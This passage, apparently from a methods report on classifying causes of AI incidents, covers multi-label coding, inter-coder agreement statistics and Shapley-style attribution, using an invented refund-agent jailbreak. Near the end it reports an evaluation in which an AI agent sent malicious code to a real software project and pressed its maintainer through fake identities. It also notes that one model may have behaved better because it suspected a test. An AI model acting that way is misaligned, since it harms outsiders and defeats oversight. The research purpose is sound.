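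### Whether the list ever ends

It is reasonable to worry that this kind of coding has no natural limit, since every incident has countless conditions behind it and every new incident suggests another category. The Defense Department's scheme has 147 nanocodes. Shappell, who defends HFACS, thinks that additions of this kind can damage a scheme. The appendix by Ezell and colleagues already has 46 factors without an organisational level.

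For a single incident, though, coders have so far recorded too few factors rather than too many. Li and colleagues' coders could mark as many of the 14 failure modes as they liked, but they marked about 1.1 per incident on average. Even the NTSB, after investigating for more than a year and a half, named only six causes and contributing factors. A condition counts only if it made the harm more likely or worse and somebody has evidence that it did, and most conditions fail one of those requirements.

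The list of categories needs a limit. Ergai's results suggest where to put it, because coders agreed more on 4 levels than on 19 categories. A database can fix its levels and a modest number of categories, and let coders describe the details in free text. If the same detail keeps appearing under "other", the maintainers can make it a category and recode the older incidents. They should publish totals only at the level of detail where their coders agree.

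## Assigning several labels and checking that coders agree

Suppose two coders read the same file on the refund-agent incident, and both are told to mark every cause that applies. Both mark misuse and deployment context, but only Coder A marks malfunction. Coder B leaves it out because the agent did what the customer asked. The database's count of malfunctions therefore depends on which coder is assigned the file. Whoever runs the database has to choose a format for the labels and then measure how often coders assign the same ones.

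### Four formats

In the simplest format, coders make a yes-or-no judgement for each kind of cause. A coder who has already found fraud must still consider competitive pressure, and each cause is counted separately. But coders can't record doubt or distinguish a decisive cause from a slight one.

Giving each record a primary label as well as secondary ones keeps the main advantage of single-label coding, which is that the totals add up. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures by AI agents, uses this format. A record can have several codes, and the first is the primary one. A separate flag marks records in which the agent's causal role is debatable. But coders who agree on every cause can still disagree about which is primary. The registry reports no agreement figures, so readers can't tell how consistently coders chose the primary code.

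Confidence tags record how sure the coder is of each label. They are useful for incidents known only from news reports, because the coder can enter a probable cause without presenting it as fact.

Finally, a coder can give every category a relevance score. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used a language model to score work tasks against each incident, from 0 (the report doesn't mention the task) to 3 (the task was exposed to AI and involved in the incident). Scores keep more detail than yes-or-no labels, and a reader can choose a cut-off later.

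A coder with the retailer's full files might fill in the four formats like this:

| Kind of cause | Yes or no | Primary and secondary | Confidence tag | Relevance (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Yes | Secondary | Known | 3 |
| Malfunction | Yes | Primary | Known | 3 |
| Deployment context | Yes | Secondary | Known | 3 |
| Competitive pressure | Yes | Secondary | Known | 2 |

The primary label here follows the "most proximal" rule, and a different rule would give a different label. The scores use an invented scale on which 3 means the harm would not have happened without this cause, 2 means the cause worked only through other causes, 1 means it may have contributed, and 0 means the coder found no role for it.

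The formats differ more when the evidence is poor. Suppose a coder has only a news story that describes the jailbreak and the missing cap and mentions that a rival had launched a similar agent six weeks earlier. A coder using yes-or-no labels must mark competitive pressure as present or absent, though the story supports neither. A coder using confidence tags can leave the cause untagged, and one using scores can enter 1.

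Relevance scores have a weakness in that they mix two measures on one scale. The 1 indicates doubt, while the 2 and the 3 indicate how much a cause contributed. A well-documented minor cause and a poorly documented major one could easily get the same score. A scoring scheme would need separate scales for evidence and contribution, and coders would have to learn both.

Most databases would probably do best to record each cause as present, absent, unresolved or not investigated (the four values from the previous section), with a confidence tag on every "present". The tags work best on individual factors. In the refund-agent incident, for example, the missing cap is a known part of the deployment context, but nobody knows whether the skipped tests would have found the jailbreak. If readers need totals that add up, a database can put a primary label in a separate field.

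### How existing schemes do it

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy is the most developed example of confidence tags, with each label marked "known" or "potential". Pittaras and McGregor (2022) designed it in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* for reports that contain little technical detail. A coder first labels the system's goal, such as translation, which is nearly always clear from the reports. The coder then uses records of earlier incidents with the same goal, along with expert knowledge, to infer the likely technology and then the likely technical failures.

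In a first batch of 41 incidents, coders recorded an average of 3.78 technical failure causes per incident. Li and colleagues' coders, who looked for the issue closest to the harm, marked about 1.1 failure modes per incident. Much of the difference probably comes from letting the first group make informed guesses, since 51% of all labels in their batch were "potential". But that percentage also includes labels for goals and technologies, so it doesn't show how many of the failure causes were guesses.

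On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, a known failure is one that "almost certainly" contributed to the incident and a potential failure is one that "probably" did, so the tags are stricter than they sound. A coder can tag the skipped testing as a potential failure if the retailer's testers would, in the coder's view, more likely than not have caught the jailbreak. If the coder thinks only that they might have caught it, the link should be marked unresolved.

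Coders who look up similar incidents may repeat earlier coders' guesses. For example, if one coder guesses that a face-recognition error came from a limited dataset, the next coder with a face-recognition case may choose the same label. The number of incidents attributed to limited datasets could then grow without any new evidence. Showing coders only the "known" labels from earlier incidents would largely prevent this. The taxonomy also covers only technical causes, so misuse and competitive pressure need separate fields.

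The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, built a taxonomy mainly about harms. CSET applied it to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and has since stopped. Two annotators classified each incident independently, and colleagues then reviewed their work, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*. Some fields, such as sector, accept several values, and many others accept "yes", "no" or "maybe".

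One of these records whether the technology can be "directly and clearly linked" to the outcome. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, "yes" means, among other things, that the harm may not have occurred if the technology had acted differently, which is a loose counterfactual test. The refund agent would get a "yes" here but a "no" on whether anyone developed or deployed the AI to do the harm, because the second question concerns the system's makers and the customer was only a user.

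CSET tells annotators to mark discrimination "yes" only on clear evidence, to mark "unsure" when accounts conflict, and never to mark discrimination just because they expect it. The same instruction would work well for competitive pressure. CSET's "maybe" is less useful because in some fields it covers both missing information and cases that are unclear in themselves.

The OECD's scheme is for people who report incidents. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out 29 criteria, of which seven are mandatory. Thirteen accept several answers:

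| Answer format | Criteria | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Several answers, sometimes with text | 13 | How the AI system relates to the incident; type of harm; severity; affected stakeholders |
| Checkbox | 6 | Wrongful or unintended use; link to the training data; link to the model |
| One answer | 2 | Breadth of deployment; highest level of autonomy |
| Text, files or a date | 8 | Title; description; date of first known occurrence |

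Including severity in the first row is odd, because its levels run from "hazard" to "disaster" and two answers could contradict each other.

The most important criterion for compound harms is how the AI system relates to the incident. Perset and colleagues give six named options for it and ask submitters to select all that apply. The retailer could select "direct cause" for the agent's malfunction, "overreliance and intentional misuse" for the jailbreak, and "human error" for the missing cap, since that option includes incorrect configuration by an operator. The retailer would have to enter the rival's launch under "other".

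Some of the options will make the data harder to use. "Overreliance and intentional misuse" puts a fraudster in the same category as a doctor who trusts a wrong diagnosis. "Direct cause" means that the AI system was the primary reason for the incident, and "contributing factor" means that it played a secondary role, so submitters who are supposed to select every option that applies also have to rank the causes.

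*RiskNet* allows several domains per incident but only one causal tag, which combines an entity, an intent and a timing. A coder could file the refund-agent incident under fraud, attacks on AI systems and lack of robustness all at once, but would still have to choose either an AI or a human as the cause. The record would show that the harm belongs to several areas of risk, but not that it had several causes.

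RiskNet's experts agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.74 on a benchmark of 2,285 incidents. But they were reviewing labels that a language model had already proposed, which probably made them agree more than if they had labelled the incidents from scratch. It's also impossible to tell from a single figure whether they agreed as well on causes as on domains.

### Comparing two sets of labels

Coders A and B from the start of this section agree on two causes and disagree on one. There are several ways to turn that into a number:

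| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if the sets are identical, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Jaccard overlap | Labels both chose ÷ labels either chose | 2/3 |
| MASI similarity | Jaccard overlap × 2/3, because one set contains the other | 4/9 |
| Hamming agreement | Matching yes-or-no decisions ÷ all decisions | 3/4 |

MASI (Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items) multiplies the Jaccard overlap of two label sets by 1 if the sets are identical, by 2/3 if one contains the other, by 1/3 if they overlap but each has a label the other lacks, and by 0 if they share no labels.

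Exact match is too strict for compound harms. Suppose a third coder marks only misuse and competitive pressure. Exact match scores both this coder and B at 0 against A, though B is much closer to A. MASI gives B 4/9 and the third coder 1/12 (an overlap of 1/4, times 1/3). That seems right, because B only left out one of A's causes, while the third coder left out two and added one that A did not mark.

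Hamming agreement is higher than the others because it counts competitive pressure, which A and B both left unmarked, as agreement. Shared blanks should count only if the coders considered the label. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) gives an example of each case. Aircraft engineers who leave most boxes on a defect checklist unticked have checked for each defect, so their blanks are informative. People who argue over whether a drawing shows a rabbit or a duck will agree that it shows no other animal, so adding more animals to the list would raise their measured agreement without making them more reliable.

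Labels that nobody uses can greatly increase Hamming agreement. In an example from Menzner and Leidner, three annotators labelled four sentences using a list of 31 kinds of bias, and Hamming agreement was 0.91. Nobody had used 20 of the labels, and agreement fell to 0.76 when those were left out.

### Correcting for chance

None of these measures allows for coders who agree by luck. Kappa does, by comparing the observed agreement Aₒ with the agreement Aₑ expected by chance:

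κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Krippendorff's alpha does the same with disagreement: α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ. It suits sets of labels because D can be any distance between two answers, such as 1 minus their MASI similarity. It also works with missing answers and any number of coders. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) used it because annotators could hear several emotions in one recording and the number of annotators varied.

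The minimum acceptable alpha is a convention. In *A framework for annotating and modelling intentions behind metaphor use* (2024), coders reached 0.77 with MASI. The researchers acknowledge the usual minimum of 0.8 but agree with specialists who consider 0.7 more reasonable for complex judgements about meaning, and judging why an AI system caused harm is at least as hard.

An overall alpha is a good summary of whether two coders describe incidents in the same way. It isn't enough for someone who wants to count one cause, because coders can be reliable on misuse and hopeless on competitive pressure. For that, each label needs its own kappa. Suppose two coders label 100 incidents:

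| | Misuse | Competitive pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders mark it | 45 | 2 |
| Only coder A marks it | 3 | 3 |
| Only coder B marks it | 3 | 3 |
| Neither marks it | 49 | 92 |
| Raw agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.88 | 0.37 |

Raw agreement is the same for both labels. But the coders agreed on only two of the eight incidents in which at least one of them saw competitive pressure.

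Combining the labels hides the problem. Alpha with Hamming distance is 0.80 for the two labels together, high enough for firm conclusions by the usual convention. Menzner and Leidner show that this combined figure is in effect an average of the separate kappas, in which a label that coders choose with frequency p has weight 2p(1 − p). The figure therefore depends less on agreement about rarer causes, and misuse counts about five times as much as competitive pressure.

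Some researchers prefer other corrections, such as Gwet's AC1, because kappa can be low for a rare label even when coders seldom disagree. But AC1 can be high even when coders agree only by chance. When Menzner and Leidner simulated annotators who assigned labels at random, each with a probability of 20%, agreement was about zero under the ordinary correction and 0.53 under AC1. Neither figure is a mistake, because the measures define chance differently, but a team that picks its measure after seeing the results can make unreliable coding look reliable. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing a measure in advance and reporting raw agreement and the frequency of each label beside it.

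### When nearly every answer is the same

The timing field in the AI Incident Database's MIT labels is an extreme case: of 988 incidents, 958 are post-deployment, 22 pre-deployment and 8 "other". If two coders ignored the reports and picked values at random in those proportions, the chance that they would agree on an incident is:

(958/988)² + (22/988)² + (8/988)² ≈ 0.94

A coder who wrote "post-deployment" for every incident without reading any of them would match 97% of the existing labels. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, so two coders who read the incidents and agreed on 95% of them would have a kappa of only about 0.16.

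RiskNet shows the same effect. The model its developers chose to classify all their incidents got the timing right 94% of the time on the test set, but its F1 score, which accounts for both wrong and missed labels, was just 0.34. The gap is even wider for subdomains, where one model not trained for the task had a Hamming accuracy of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.07. For an incident with only one subdomain, leaving all 25 blank would give a Hamming accuracy of 0.96.

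Agreement figures for several labels can mislead when they are reported without the labels' frequencies. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) used a language model to mark which of several reparative actions followed each of 1,060 incidents. It reports 93% reliability between human coders for actions and 87% accuracy for the model. These results may be excellent, but if most actions are absent from most incidents, much of both figures could come from agreement that an action was absent.

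A low kappa on a rare label doesn't prove that coders were careless. When only 22 of 988 incidents are pre-deployment, a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply. It helps to report how often the second coder applied the label when the first had, which is 2 times out of 5 for competitive pressure in the invented table. Database maintainers can also test coders on a sample with extra cases of the rare cause. The kappa from that sample won't apply to the whole database, where the label is rarer, but the test will show whether coders recognise the cause.

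### Language models as coders

Language models now do much of this work. In Mylius's original pipeline for the AI Incident Database, the model classifies each incident in one request and rates the severity of the harms in another. It bases the ratings only on a structured list of the harms, because commentary in the news reports had led to wrong ratings. It also writes a short reason for each decision, so people can trace mistakes. In early spot checks, about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

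In June 2026, the MIT AI Risk Repository published a pilot that compared eight models with human experts. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified ten incidents independently, following the same instructions as the models and using only the raw reports. They then discussed their differences and agreed on labels, which became the standard for judging the models.

The reviewers didn't agree especially well. For the two ordered scales, the team measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act. By a common rule of thumb, these count as "fair" and "moderate".

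Several models matched or beat this human level on severity, the causal categories and the risk domain. The EU risk level was harder, and there four of the eight models agreed with the consensus less often than chance would predict. The team then had one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, read the models' reasoning and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human level on all five taxonomies.

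This evidence is encouraging but limited. With ten incidents, changing one label moves an exact-match score by ten percentage points. The team also tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents that had prompted them, though it plans to hold some incidents back in future. The comparison slightly favours the models, because they were scored against a consensus from which discussion had probably removed some individual mistakes, while each reviewer was scored against another individual. A score of 0.31 is also not a demanding target. The pilot suggests that a good model can be about as consistent as one expert, which is useful for a database without the budget for two.

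It is less informative about compound harms, because the models had to choose one category in each taxonomy. For future work, the team proposes relevance scores. A model might then give the refund-agent incident high scores for both malicious actors and system failures, and a low score for the domain that includes competition. The tracker already does something similar for harms, rating severity separately for each of 13 types. But the proposal doesn't define "relevance", so a low score for competition could mean that competition mattered little or that the reports hardly mentioned it.

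*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three language models vote on which of 20 security risks, if any, each of 6,639 incidents belonged to, and treated split votes as a sign of an ambiguous case. A database could send these cases to a human coder, who would probably find many compound harms among them.

Agreement doesn't rule out a compound harm, though. For *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the paper's author and an engineer at Meta each sorted 20 incidents into six classes and agreed on every one, for a kappa of 1.00. But the engineer had flagged four of the incidents as structurally ambiguous. Two of these involved invented legal advice or citations, where the mechanism was a model's hallucination and the consequence was legal liability. Both coders resolved the ambiguity by choosing the consequence, which left the hallucination out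 of both records.

Models can also make evidence look firmer than it is. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used one model to extract the responses to AI incidents from news articles, and a second to check 375 of the extracted statements. The second model rated 87% of them faithful to the article. Most of the others had dropped the article's hedging or its attribution to a source. When a model codes causes, the same error would turn "potential" into "known", or a plaintiff's allegation into a fact.

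### Signs that the coding has gone wrong

The most obvious danger of allowing several labels is that coders will use all of them. They are especially likely to overuse deployment context, since every system runs in some setting. Agreement figures may not reveal the problem, because two coders who assign all four causes to every incident agree perfectly even though their labels don't distinguish one incident from another. The warning signs are a rising number of labels per incident and a label that is applied to nearly every incident.

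The best remedy is to require evidence for each label. The codebook in *Whose Risks Count?* requires the shortest exact quotation that supports each label, and a label is void if its quotation isn't in the reports. When no passage supports a value, coders must enter "unknown" rather than rely on general knowledge. Coders should also note what each cause did, because a quotation may show only that the cause was present. It also helps to include a few incidents with only one cause, such as the faked receipt from an image generator that had no rule against faking receipts, without telling coders, to identify those who assign too many causes and need more training.

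The opposite mistake is to assume that a harm didn't occur because the report doesn't mention it. Checkboxes make this mistake more likely, because a blank box can mean "no", "don't know" or "didn't look". MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* page explains that the lowest rating on the tracker's severity scale, "Negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of that type.

Blank entries also inflate measured agreement. If a news story doesn't mention competition and both coders leave the box blank, a program will count that as agreement that competition played no part. Menzner and Leidner warn against entering missing decisions as zeros for this reason. A database that uses "not investigated" as a separate value can measure both whether coders agree that anyone looked for a cause and, when someone did, whether they agree on the answer.

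Coders also disagree when the rules conflict, which is more likely when a case can have several labels. Popchanovska and colleagues wrote careful rules for responses that fit two categories. Under one rule, a regulator's fine counts only as enforcement. But in their table of worked examples, a $10 million fine and an order for an audit count as both enforcement and a financial remedy. Coders who followed the rule would disagree with coders who followed the example, though neither group would be at fault. A low kappa on a single label is often the first sign of such a conflict, so it makes sense to reread the codebook before blaming the coders. Popchanovska and colleagues also left these rules out of the instructions to the model that did the classifying, so the model couldn't follow them.

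Finally, coders' standards drift. Over months, one coder may become quicker to call something a malfunction while another becomes more cautious. A language model's ratings also change when its developer updates it or somebody edits the instructions, and some models are inconsistent even without such changes. When the MIT team ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 gave the same rating 94% of the time on average, while the least consistent model did so 69% of the time.

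The timing labels may show drift of this kind. An earlier copy of the AI Incident Database's totals listed 838 post-deployment incidents and 31 pre-deployment ones, while the later copy lists 958 and 22. Adding incidents can't reduce a count, so at least nine of the 31 must have changed labels or left the set. The new labels may well be better, but anyone who compared the totals without knowing about the change would think pre-deployment causes had become rarer.

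To catch drift in how coders apply labels, a database's maintainers can have every coder, human or model, relabel a fixed set of incidents every few months. Comparing how often each coder uses each label over time will also show whose labeling has changed. The maintainers should save every coder's labels from before any discussion, since coders may agree afterwards only because they negotiated. The maintainers should also store the codebook and model versions with each record, and recode older incidents when either changes.

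## Weighing causes within one incident and counting them across many

Even when coders agree on every label, the labels don't show how much each cause mattered. People often want percentages, such as 60% for misuse and 40% for the missing safeguard. In the refund-agent incident, the retailer would have lost nothing without the jailbreak, and a $100 cap would have saved $3,900 of the $4,000. Measured by how much of the loss would have been avoided, the jailbreak accounts for 100% and the missing cap for 97.5%. Both figures are right, and they add up to more than 100% because most of the loss needed both causes.

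### Why the shares can exceed 100%

Epidemiologists have a standard way of thinking about multiple causes, which Kenneth Rothman introduced in 1976 and which Rothman and Greenland summarize in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (2005). A "sufficient cause" is a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the disease, and each condition in the set is a "component cause". A disease can have several sufficient causes, and one component can belong to more than one of them. The NESS test in law rests on much the same idea, but lawyers apply the test to single events, while epidemiologists use the idea to reason about thousands of cases.

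Rothman and Greenland illustrate the arithmetic with invented rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people per year:

| | Non-drinkers | Drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

If the people who both smoke and drink had never smoked, their rate would be 3 instead of 12, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75%. If they had never drunk alcohol, their rate would be 4, so drinking accounts for 8 of every 12, or 67%. The shares add up to 142% because cases that needed both causes are counted twice. Adding more causes can raise the sum without limit.

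The percentages of cases that different causes contribute to can add up to more than 100%, because one case can have several causes. Scientists have made mistakes by forgetting this. In the 1970s, an unpublished paper from the US National Institutes of Health attributed as much as 40% of cancer to exposures at work. Some critics replied by adding up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and arguing that much less than 40% was left. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious, since a person's job and diet can both contribute to the same cancer. The 40% may still have been too high for other reasons. Someone who reads that misuse contributed to 70% of AI incidents could make the same mistake by concluding that competitive pressure contributed to at most 30%.

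### Dividing a reduction between two fixes

Suppose the refund agent makes 100 wrongful payouts a month, all after jailbreaks. The retailer tries two fixes on the same set of requests. One is a cap that blocks large refunds. The other is adversarial training, in which developers train the model further on examples of jailbreaks so that it learns to resist them. These are the wrongful payouts that remain:

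| | No adversarial training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 100 | 40 |
| Cap | 20 | 8 |

The cap alone prevents 80 payouts, training alone prevents 60, and the two together prevent 92. The separate reductions add up to 140, 48 more than the joint reduction. The simplest explanation is that either fix would have stopped 48 of the payouts, only the cap would have stopped 32, only the training would have stopped 12, and neither would have stopped the other 8.

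But the table doesn't prove this. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, show that identical totals can come from different mixtures of individual cases. As many as 12 payouts might have been stopped only by both fixes together, because the customer had two ways to get the money. In that case, either fix would have stopped 60 payouts, only the cap would have stopped another 20, and there would be none that only the training would have stopped, yet the four totals would be the same. The retailer could find out which mixture it had only by replaying individual payouts under each condition.

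*Sufficient component cause simulations*, a paper on teaching Rothman's model, points out that diseases can also be overdetermined, with more than one sufficient cause complete at once. The reduction in cases from removing one cause can therefore understate how many cases that cause contributed to, as well as overlap with the reductions from removing other causes.

If the shares have to add up to 92, someone must decide what to do with the overlap. Adding the fixes one at a time gives a total of 92 in either order, but the order changes the split:

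| Order | Cap prevents | Training prevents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap first | 80 | 12 | 92 |
| Training first | 32 | 60 | 92 |
| Average | 56 | 36 | 92 |

The average is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the gains from cooperation among the players in a game. With two fixes, it splits their overlap equally, so the cap gets 80 − 24 = 56 and the training gets 60 − 24 = 36.

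Epidemiologists use the same calculation. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, call each step a "sequential attributable fraction" and the result an "average attributable fraction". They applied the calculation to ten risk factors for stroke, which have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so they recommend averaging over a random sample of at least 1,000 orders.

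### What the Shapley split assumes

The split is only as accurate as the four numbers it is calculated from. The retailer obtained them by trying each fix on the same requests. If it had instead compared shops that have caps with shops that don't, the difference might have arisen because shops with caps are more careful in general. Ferguson and colleagues joke that a careless calculation could attribute heart disease to doctor visits.

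Small samples are another difficulty, because Shapley shares add up to the total effect even when they are mostly noise. *Metabolic syndrome and liver fibrosis in nondiabetic MASLD*, a 2026 medical study, divided an effect among five components and found that none of their shares differed significantly from zero. The researchers sensibly treat their ranking of the components as descriptive.

The calculation also gives equal weight to every order in which the fixes could be made, although a retailer makes them in only one. A retailer with neither fix gains 80 from the cap, while one that has already trained its agent gains 32. Neither gains the average of 56, so the separate and joint reductions are better guides to what to do next.

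The choice of which causes to list matters even more. Suppose that without the hurry to launch, staff would have put both fixes in place, so removing the hurry also prevents 92 payouts. Averaging over the six possible orders of the three causes assigns 38 payouts to the hurry, 32 to the missing cap and 22 to the missing training. The missing cap's share falls from 56 to 32, even though a cap prevents as many payouts as before.

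Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, propose using a fixed order of causes instead of an average. If the order runs from the earliest cause to the latest, this method assigns all 92 to the hurry and none to the other two causes. That is reasonable for finding where the trouble began, but strange for the engineer who has to prevent the next payout.

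For the same reasons, a Shapley share doesn't measure blame. The calculation ignores what people knew, what they intended and what they had a duty to do. The version with two fixes leaves out the customers who wrote the jailbreaks. Adding them would give them the same share whether they typed the prompts deliberately or by accident.

### Choosing a primary cause

A database may still want to name one primary cause for each incident. Its coders could choose the cause nearest to the harm, the one with the largest effect, the one that was easiest to prevent or the one that involved the most fault. Death statistics add another possibility, the condition that started the process. In the refund-agent incident, these grounds lead to different answers:

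| Ground | Cause selected | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness to the harm | Malfunction | The agent drops its rule just before it pays |
| Size of effect | Misuse or malfunction | Without either, the retailer loses nothing; with a $100 cap, it still loses $100 |
| Ease of prevention | Deployment context | One setting would have saved $3,900 |
| Culpability | Misuse | The customer committed fraud, while the staff were careless |
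| Start of the process | Competitive pressure | The rival's launch set off the hurry |

All four kinds of cause appear in the table.

Nearness to the harm is the easiest criterion to apply when weighing causes, but it gives the most weight to whatever acted last. Rothman and Greenland give the example of a light switch. A light needs power, sound wiring, a working bulb and a closed switch, but people think of the switch as the cause because it is usually the last of these to change. When the bulb burns out, they remember that the light depends on it too.

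The size of a cause's effect depends on which other causes happen to be common, so it is a less scientific measure than it sounds. Rothman and Greenland describe a breed of chicken that gets yellow legs if it eats yellow corn. A farmer who keeps several breeds and feeds them all yellow corn will see only one breed affected and call the condition genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only that breed and feeds some of the birds white corn, will blame the diet. On both farms, the birds need both the genes and the corn to get yellow legs.

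AI incidents can mislead people about how much each cause contributed. If many retailers use the same model but only some set a cap, the missing cap will seem to explain the large losses. If none sets a cap but their models differ, the choice of model will seem to explain them. An estimate of how much a cause contributed therefore applies only to a specific group of deployments and period.

How easy a cause is to prevent depends on who is trying to prevent it. The retailer can set a cap in minutes, while the company that built the model can't set the retailer's cap but could train the model to resist jailbreaks. Ease of prevention also changes as tools improve, so old records may go out of date. Culpability is the least suitable basis for choosing a primary cause, because fault belongs in a separate field. Databases that need a primary cause would do best to choose the one closest to the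 harm, since that choice depends least on who is reading the record, and to call the field "closest cause" so that nobody mistakes it for the most important one.

### Replaying an incident with one condition changed

Estimates like those for the cap and the training need evidence about what would have happened otherwise. Investigators can sometimes get this evidence directly for AI systems by rerunning the same model with one condition changed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, did this after an incident in its own tests. OpenAI has also tested safeguards retrospectively against one of its own incidents.

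In July 2026, AISI was measuring how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

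AISI lists several contributing factors. The agent was persistent, the task was hard and sometimes misconfigured, and the agent had open internet access. Nobody had built monitoring for the evaluation or explicitly told the agent to avoid social engineering. A coder would record both malfunction and deployment context.

AISI published its replays that October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). An agent on a long task periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code, edited it, and let the model continue for a limited number of steps. A simulator with no internet access supplied the responses to its actions. The edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The researchers tested nine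 levels of editing, from no edits to 16, with 25 runs at each.

Mythos 5 continued the attack just as often when it had more evidence, and it did so in all 25 runs with 16 edits. When the researchers asked the model about the situation separately, after about four edits it answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Supplying information about the maintainer didn't stop the attack, so the model's lack of that information was probably not a necessary cause. With the 16 edits and an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

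That is strong evidence that an explicit prohibition can help, though with only 25 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The results don't show how to divide the credit between the prohibition and the evidence, because the researchers tested the evidence alone and both together, but not the prohibition alone. The Shapley split would give the prohibition credit for all 22 prevented attacks if it would have prevented the same ones alone, but only 11 if it would have prevented none, with the other 11 going to the evidence. Another 25 runs with the prohibition alone would have narrowed this range considerably.

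Replacing the model also made a difference. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, never continued, but the researchers suspect it may have done better partly because it more often recognised that it might be in an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison because it too often treated the setting as simulated.

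For the replays, the researchers also reworded the original incident's starting summary, which had misleadingly described real people as simulated. Instructions about scope would normally appear in the task prompt, and a model might treat them differently there. Most of the factors on AISI's list, including internet access, monitoring and the misconfigured task, stayed the same throughout, so the replays don't show how much any of those mattered.

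Where a run starts also matters. Of the 10 runs with unsanctioned actions, 9 used Mythos 5. AISI used it in 43 runs, so the rate was about 21%. In the replays it continued the attack nearly every time, because each replay began when the attack was already under way. The replays are therefore better evidence of what stops such an attack than of what starts one. Järviniemi and colleagues tested a broader set of 100 simulated scenarios that began earlier, and Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. When it didn't, its written reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, which suggests that it might have tried more often in a less restrictive setting.

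A retailer could do better with its refund agent, because its incident is simpler. It would need to keep the exact model version, the settings and the chat log, and then run every combination of conditions many times, since a model's answers vary. But nobody can rerun the meeting where its managers decided to match the rival, so replays will produce much more reliable figures for technical causes than for organisational ones. Readers may wrongly conclude that the causes with figures matter more.

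### Four ways to count causes across incidents

Most database maintainers will never replay their incidents, so they have to work from labels. A cause's any-mention rate is the share of incidents in which it appears, and its primary-cause share is the share in which it is the primary cause. Fractional counting gives each incident a total weight of 1 and divides that weight among its causes. Co-occurrence tables count the incidents in which two causes appear together.

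Consider a database of 100 invented incidents, coded by people who always choose the closest cause as primary:

| Causes recorded | Primary cause | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and deployment context | Misuse | 40 |
| Malfunction only | Malfunction | 30 |
| Malfunction and deployment context | Malfunction | 18 |
| Misuse, deployment context and competitive pressure | Misuse | 12 |

The fractional count gives each cause in an incident an equal share, so misuse receives 40 × ½ + 12 × ⅓ = 24.

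| Cause | Primary cause | Any mention | Fractional count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | **52** | 52 | 24 |
| Malfunction | 48 | 48 | **39** |
| Deployment context | 0 | **70** | 33 |
| Competitive pressure | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 182 | 100 |

Each method ranks a different cause first. Deployment context contributes to more incidents than any other cause, but it is never the primary cause. The any-mention column adds up to 182 because the incidents have an average of 1.82 recorded causes.

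Malfunction comes first in the fractional count because 30 of its incidents have no other recorded cause and give it their full weight. If the coders had only short news stories about a chatbot's mistakes for those incidents, they may have had no way to learn about other causes. Fractional counts thus give more weight to causes recorded in poorly investigated incidents. When better evidence reveals a missing safeguard, malfunction's count falls, even though the malfunction contributed just as much to the harm.

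The choice of weights is also somewhat arbitrary. In *Quantifying cause-related mortality by weighting multiple causes of death*, Piffaretti, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues (2016) compare equal weights with a rule that gives the underlying cause a fixed weight and divides the rest among the other causes. They set the fixed weight at 0.5 and acknowledge that this number is subjective, but point out that the weight of 1 that ordinary death statistics give the underlying cause is subjective too.

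Here is the co-occurrence table for the same incidents, with each cause's any-mention count on the diagonal:

| | Misuse | Malfunction | Deployment context | Competitive pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 52 | 0 | 52 | 12 |
| Malfunction | 0 | 48 | 18 | 0 |
| Deployment context | 52 | 18 | 70 | 12 |
| Competitive pressure | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

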